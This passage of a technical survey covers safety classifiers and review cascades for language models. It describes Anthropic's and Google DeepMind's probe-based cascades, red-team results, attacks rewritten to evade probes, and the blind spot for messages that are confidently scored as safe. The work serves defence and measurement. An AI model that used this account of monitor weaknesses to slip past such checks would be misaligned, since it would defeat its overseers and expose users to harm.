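| Two of three | 24.3 | 3 | 89% | block |

With costs of 100, 5 and 1, neither group should go to a reviewer. The number of votes is useful because it changes the probability of harm, and the operator can apply the cost rule to that probability. Filters with correlated errors would produce different probabilities, which the operator would have to measure on labelled traffic.

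Yu and colleagues included both signals in their model of the classifier's errors, along with confidence, entropy and distance from the training data. Removing any one kind of signal never raised the cost and lowered it by at most 0.011 per day. On 12 other classifiers, the full model did not reliably beat the classifier's own confidence after recalibration. This suggests that an operator should try recalibration before adding more signals, though the evidence comes from a single task with simulated reviewers.

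### When reviewers make mistakes

If a reviewer is right with probability a, whether or not the message is harmful, the expected cost of escalating becomes:

1 + (1 − a)(100p + 5(1 − p))

| Reviewer accuracy | Escalate from | Escalate up to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.013 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.017 | 0.24 |

The upper limit for escalation falls quickly as reviewer accuracy drops, because a reviewer who sees many harmful messages will let some of them through. At p = 0.5, blocking costs 2.5, while a review with 90% accuracy costs 6.25. Below an accuracy of about 60%, no message is worth escalating.

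Research on "learning to defer" accounts for the reviewer's ability from the start. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that input. The expert can be more likely to be right even when the classifier is confident, since the expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the history of an account.

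Reviewers also differ in accuracy and capacity. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimate each reviewer's chance of error and assign cases within individual workload limits. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

The calculation should use the reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases, which are often the hardest. In Yu and colleagues' test, the classifier was right on 93% of the days it escalated, so a reviewer had to be right on more than 93% of those days to improve overall accuracy. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those with 95% raised it to 93.6%.

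When reviewers were 70% accurate, adjusting the rule for their errors reduced the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563. A well-chosen automatic threshold with no reviewers cost far less, at 0.596, partly because the rule compares a review only with the classifier's verdict at a threshold of 0.5. For a day with a 0.2 probability of dangerous warmth, a "safe" verdict has an expected cost of 20 and a review 7.7, so the system escalates. Raising the alarm without a review would have cost only 2.4. A three-action rule avoids this mistake because it always compares a review with both automatic actions.

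### Misses that no reviewer sees

Under every rule so far, a harmful message that scores 0.001 falls below the band, so the system allows it and no reviewer labels it. In the million-message service, reviewers who check all 1,090 flagged messages find 90 harmful ones, and they would find the same 90 whether the filter had missed none or 10,000. Retraining or recalibrating on their labels can correct the scores of flagged messages, but the labels provide no direct evidence about the rest.

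Lykouris and Weng's method reserves some review time for posts whose labels would most improve the classifier, which they call selective sampling. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the same problem in systems that keep the language model fixed and improve only the escalation rule, using delayed human feedback on the escalated cases. Targeted labelling helps when the system can detect that a message resembles few earlier ones, but it can still miss an attack that looks like a familiar kind of harmless message.

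The remedy is to audit some allowed messages at random. An attacker can't avoid such an audit by finding wording with a low score, because the score doesn't affect the selection. But the audit must be large. If a share m of the audited messages is harmful, the number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is about 3/m. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, set a stricter goal, estimating the share to within 20% with 95% probability. That requires:

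n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − m) / m

| Share of audited messages that are harmful | To find at least one | To estimate the share within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

At the base rate of one in 10,000, an audit of all traffic would need about 30,000 labels to be reasonably sure of finding one harmful message, and almost a full day's traffic to estimate the rate well. Auditing only allowed messages would need more labels, because the filter has already removed most of the harmful ones. About one in 100,000 allowed messages is harmful, so estimating that share to within 20% would require labelling every allowed message for ten days.

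Small audits can still detect large failures. An operator who audits 1,000 allowed messages a day would find one of the ten harmful messages that the classifier usually misses each day about once every 100 days. If a new attack got 1,000 harmful messages through each day, the same audit would find about one a day, with a 95% chance of finding at least one within three days. The audit would take nearly as much reviewer time as reviewing all the flags.

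Wei and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by grouping messages by classifier score and sampling at random within each group. They label more messages in groups that mix harmful and harmless content. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people provide the labels. In a test on online comments, 4.1% of the comments were toxic but missed by a keyword filter, and the best version of the method saved up to half the labels. The test also shows why audits matter, since the filter was right on nearly 95% of comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones, and the second figure could not have been calculated from the comments it removed.

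Pinterest has run daily audits for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts more often if they have many views or a high risk score. The company corrects for this by giving a post with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the usual weight. Every post has some chance of selection, so the estimate of prevalence does not depend on the classifier's threshold. But this design is least efficient for confident misses. Their low scores make them unlikely to enter the sample, and the few that do count so heavily that they make the estimate unstable.

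A language model labels Pinterest's samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. If the labeller catches a share r of harmful posts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the true rate is:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues point out that when harm is rare, most of the posts the labeller flags are false alarms. With one harmful post in 10,000 and an f of 0.1%, more than 90% of the flagged posts would be harmless. It therefore makes sense for people to check whatever the model flags. At these rates, an audit of 30,000 messages would flag about 30 harmless messages and 3 harmful ones, which one person could read in an hour or so.

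Human checks of the flags can't recover harmful messages that the labelling model misses. *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024) used a Claude model to rate a random sample of Claude.ai conversations for concerning behaviour and compared the ratings with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of similar conversations, the ratings and flags had a correlation of 0.71. Groups with high concern ratings but few flags may have contained harm that the classifiers missed. Because the comparison treated the model's ratings as the truth, it couldn't reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

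## How working cascades use classifier scores

In most deployed systems, the first reviewer of an escalated message is another classifier, because people can read only a tiny share of the traffic. Such a cascade runs a cheap first stage on everything and a costlier second stage on the share p that the first stage escalates. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per message, the average cost is:

c₁ + p · c₂

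Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published detailed descriptions of their cascades in January 2026. The companies use the first-stage score differently, but neither treats it as a probability.

### Escalating everything above a threshold

Anthropic's system tries to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe it, the first stage is a linear probe that scores the exchange continuously while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

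z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system refuses only if z exceeds the final threshold, so it never refuses on the probe's score alone. Suppose the probe gives the Equifax question a logit of 3.5 and the final threshold is 0. The question can still pass, but only if the second classifier gives it a logit below −4.3, which corresponds to a score of about 0.014.

Anthropic tested the system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of messages, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared all but about one in 110 of the escalated messages.

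The cost formula shows how much compute the probe saves. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 times the amount needed to run the second stage on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so the new figure is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same saving.

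The comparison covered four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computation | Refused on real traffic | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
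| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

For the first two systems, the researchers set thresholds that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the third, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming. All three then refused less than 0.1% of real traffic, but one refused twice as much as the others, so the refusal rate on public data is only a rough guide to the rate in use.

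In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming the probe-based system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that got all eight questions answered in enough detail. This is a good result, but only modest evidence that the system is more robust than the first one in the table. If the two were equally robust, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. There is strong evidence that the probe-based system needs much less compute. Testers in the same programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

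The probe also adds information. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, its scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than those of a smaller language-model classifier did. Averaging the probe with Haiku let fewer attacks through than averaging the two language models, although the second pair takes more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku. An operator would need this kind of diversity to use disagreement between classifiers as a warning, but Anthropic's system uses it only to get a better average.

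### Escalating the middle

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score s:

- s at or below τ₁: treat the prompt as safe
- s between τ₁ and τ₂: ask a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash
- s at or above τ₂: treat the prompt as an attack

In the middle band, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's. The researchers first tried a band centered on the probe's threshold, but they consider this suboptimal because the two kinds of error aren't equally serious.

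The better method chooses τ₁ and τ₂ from labelled validation prompts. It starts with every prompt assigned to the language model, then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, treating the lowest scores as safe and the highest as attacks. Because the prompts are labelled, the method can calculate how much error each reassignment adds, and it always continues from the end where saving a call adds the least error. This produces a curve of error against the number of language model calls, and each point on the curve corresponds to a pair of thresholds or a random mix of two pairs.

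"Error" here uses the same weights as before: 50 for ordinary false alarms, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. The weights multiply error rates, not individual errors, so an extra percentage point of ordinary false positives counts ten times as much as an extra point of false negatives. In the service with one harmful message in 10,000, the first is about 10,000 false alarms a day and the second is one missed attack. Under these weights, one missed attack is therefore as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

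The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash alone. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash alone. Beyond some point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong. Most of the error bars overlap, however, so the ranking of these options could be due to chance.

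The first stage has to work on very long prompts too, and simple probes did not. Kramár and colleagues trained these probes only on short prompts:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
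| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (not a probe) | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 50 tokens in such a prompt have a logit of 20 and all the others have −2, the average is −1.999, so the linear probe gives the prompt nearly the same score as an ordinary one. Using the highest running average avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

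An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

A cascade built on the averaging probe would have missed nearly all the attacks that the probe missed. The probe gives a long attack about the same score as a long piece of harmless code, and the cascade never sends Flash a prompt that scores below τ₁.

### Escalating by rank

An operator can also fix the share of messages to escalate, then escalate those with the highest scores. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* as a way to catch conversations that could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than misuse and includes, for example, a patient's urgent medical question.

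One cascade for detecting high-stakes conversations sends the k% of conversations whose probe scores rank closest to the median to a language model, then averages the model's score with the probe's. With k = 10, these are the conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The cascade uses the median instead of 0.5 because its probes mostly underestimated the stakes, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest uncertainty.

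On the study's test sets, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well when it saw only 40% of conversations as when it saw all of them. Even language models that were worse than the probe generally improved the combined score, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The cascade didn't beat the best language model, a prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters, but it came close and used much less compute.

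The median score is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In the million-message service, the median message is almost certainly harmless. Even with k = 90, the language model would not receive the 50,000 highest-scoring messages, which should include most of the 100 harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this routing for a deployed system.

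Another of their results favours one-sided escalation. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. They argue that a first stage could run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more, because a false alarm there only uses some computation. Anthropic's probe is used in the same way but escalates a much smaller share of traffic. It flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, which matters less when a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

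The first stage of a cascade can measure something other than harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 systems begin with a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation is about biology, and only then run a check that uses more compute. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.97 from such a classifier would mean a 97% probability that the conversation is about biology, but would not indicate whether the user means harm.

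### Confident "safe" scores get no second look

The designs differ mainly in how they treat high scores:

| Design | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | allow | escalate above one threshold | escalate |
| Google DeepMind | allow | escalate | block |
| High-stakes probes | keep the probe's score | escalate | keep the probe's score |

If a probe scores the Equifax question at 0.97, Anthropic's design sends it to a second stage, while Google DeepMind's blocks it if 0.97 is above τ₂. The cost-based band explains the difference. With a false alarm at 5 and a human review at 1, its upper limit was 0.80. If the reviewer is instead a classifier that costs 0.01, the limit rises to 0.998, and the system should block almost nothing without a second check. One-sided escalation is therefore close to the optimal policy under the cost rule when the second stage is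 accurate and has a low cost.

In all of these designs, no second classifier checks a message that the first stage confidently scores as safe, so the cascade can't catch more attacks than the first stage flags or escalates. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 20.7%. Flash therefore caught some attacks that the probe missed, and these made up at least 21.8% of all the rewritten attacks. In a cascade, Flash could catch only those that the probe scored above τ₁.

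Anthropic sets a low first threshold so that fewer attacks avoid the second stage. The probe escalates 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses, so an attack has to score far lower to avoid escalation than it would to avoid refusal by a probe working alone. But developers can test a first threshold only against attacks they know about. A new kind of attack that scores like ordinary traffic would pass through any of these cascades, and only a check that ignores the score, such as a random audit, would be likely to reveal it.

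### Setting thresholds without probabilities

All three designs work without calibrated probabilities. Anthropic sets thresholds using a target refusal rate and a collection of known attacks, Google DeepMind uses errors counted on labelled prompts, and McKenzie and colleagues use ranks. If someone applied a strictly increasing function to the first-stage scores and set the thresholds again in the same way, the cascade would escalate the same messages.

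Combining two scores requires more than a ranking, because the result depends on their scales. If the probe's logits doubled, Anthropic would have to halve the probe's weight from 0.55 to 0.275 to get the same decisions. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their simple average assumes comparable scales. In both cases, the scales only have to be known and stable.

The combined score, a weighted average of the classifiers' logits, wouldn't be a calibrated probability even if both inputs were. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and two calibrated classifiers each give a message a score of 0.5, or a logit of 0. Any weighted average of the logits is also 0, which converts to a probability of 50%. But a score of 0.5 means that each classifier's evidence multiplied the odds of harm by 9,999, from 1 to 9,999 to even. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9,999 to 1 that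 the message is harmful. The average can still rank messages well, which is enough for applying a threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues deliberately give up one kind of calibration. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary logistic training would push the probe's score for that paragraph to 0.5, the correct probability that the exchange will end badly. ProbGuard aims for this kind of prediction, but it would cause false alarms in a probe that can interrupt a reply at any token, since nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by the exponential of its logit, averaged over 16 tokens during training. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can score the opening as safe with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm gets a large weight.

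This change in the loss, together with the averaging, made the probe better at stopping attacks when the researchers held its refusal rate on WildChat at 0.1%, although its score became less accurate as a probability estimate.

### When a fixed threshold moves to new data

Calibration is useful when an operator chooses a confidence threshold on one dataset and keeps it on another. This is why Pham and colleagues' calibration penalty let their guard keep more cases. For each version of the guard, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on their development data that still accepted at least 80% of verdicts, then applied it unchanged to the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

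| Benchmark | Deferred, without calibration penalty | Deferred, with penalty | F1 on accepted cases, without | F1 on accepted cases, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (records of AI agents' actions) | 65.9% | 26.7% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents and written policies) | 58.1% | 21.7% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (user-defined policies) | 59.3% | 24.1% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

Out of a million cases, a review team that expected at most 200,000 would have received between 581,000 and 659,000 without the penalty, and between 217,000 and 267,000 with it. F1 was higher without the penalty, probably because the cases the guard kept were easier.

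If an operator can collect some unlabelled traffic in the new format, it is simpler to score that traffic and set the threshold at the confidence level that 80% of verdicts exceed. This brings deferrals close to 20% without labels or calibration. The penalty is more useful when new formats appear without warning or when each one has too few messages to set a threshold.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a band with fixed limits. CTO is a small cybersecurity model that can answer a question such as "Is this request an attack?" by returning a probability almost immediately or by taking longer to write out an answer. In several tests, it wrote an answer only if the probability was between 0.3 and 0.7. Mayoral-Vilches had calibrated the probabilities with a temperature of 2.0, which cut the expected calibration error on one dataset from 12.6% to 5.2%. A fixed band depends on this calibration,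 because without it the same limits would cover a range of raw logits half as wide.

In a test of recognising refusals among 600 chatbot replies, about 29 of the 31 wrong fast answers were for the 90 or so replies inside the band. The fast answers were right 94.8% of the time overall, and 99.6% of the time for the 85% of replies outside the band.

Finding likely mistakes helps only if the second stage can correct them. On another 600 replies, the fast answers were 96.5% accurate and the written ones about 77%. The cascade scored 82.3%, far below the fast answers alone. In a test on finding vulnerabilities in code, the two kinds of answer were closer in quality and often wrong about different cases. With an escalation rule chosen on validation data, the cascade reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe code) of 90.2%, against 84.1% for the fast answers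 and 88.8% for the written ones. The gain over the written answers was within the margin of error, but the cascade wrote answers for only 36% of cases.

The band was less impressive on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 benign ones that resemble them:

| Rule | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
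| Fast score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade, escalating 0.3 to 0.7 | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Written answer for every request | 96.6% | 14.3% |

The cascade generated answers for about 34% of requests. Lowering the threshold on the fast score from 0.3 to 0.2 had almost the same effect without generating any answers. The results of the cascade and the lower threshold differed by only three benign requests, so there is little evidence that the second stage improved the trade-off.

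A fixed threshold failed most clearly on prompt injections. Mayoral-Vilches used the fast score to screen 165 documents containing injected instructions and 70 harmless ones, with a threshold of 0.5 chosen in advance. The score ranked the attacks above the harmless documents nearly perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9983, but the threshold caught only 21 of the 165 attacks. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught 46, so a system that escalated scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would have let the other 119 through as confidently safe.

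The AUROC shows how much better a different threshold could have done. With 165 attacks and 70 harmless documents, there are 11,550 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9983 means that the harmless document scored higher in only about 20 of them. So at most about 20 attacks scored below the highest-scoring harmless document, and a threshold just above that document would have caught at least about 145 attacks with no false alarms on this set. An operator could find such a threshold from harmless documents alone, but 70 are too few, because even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.
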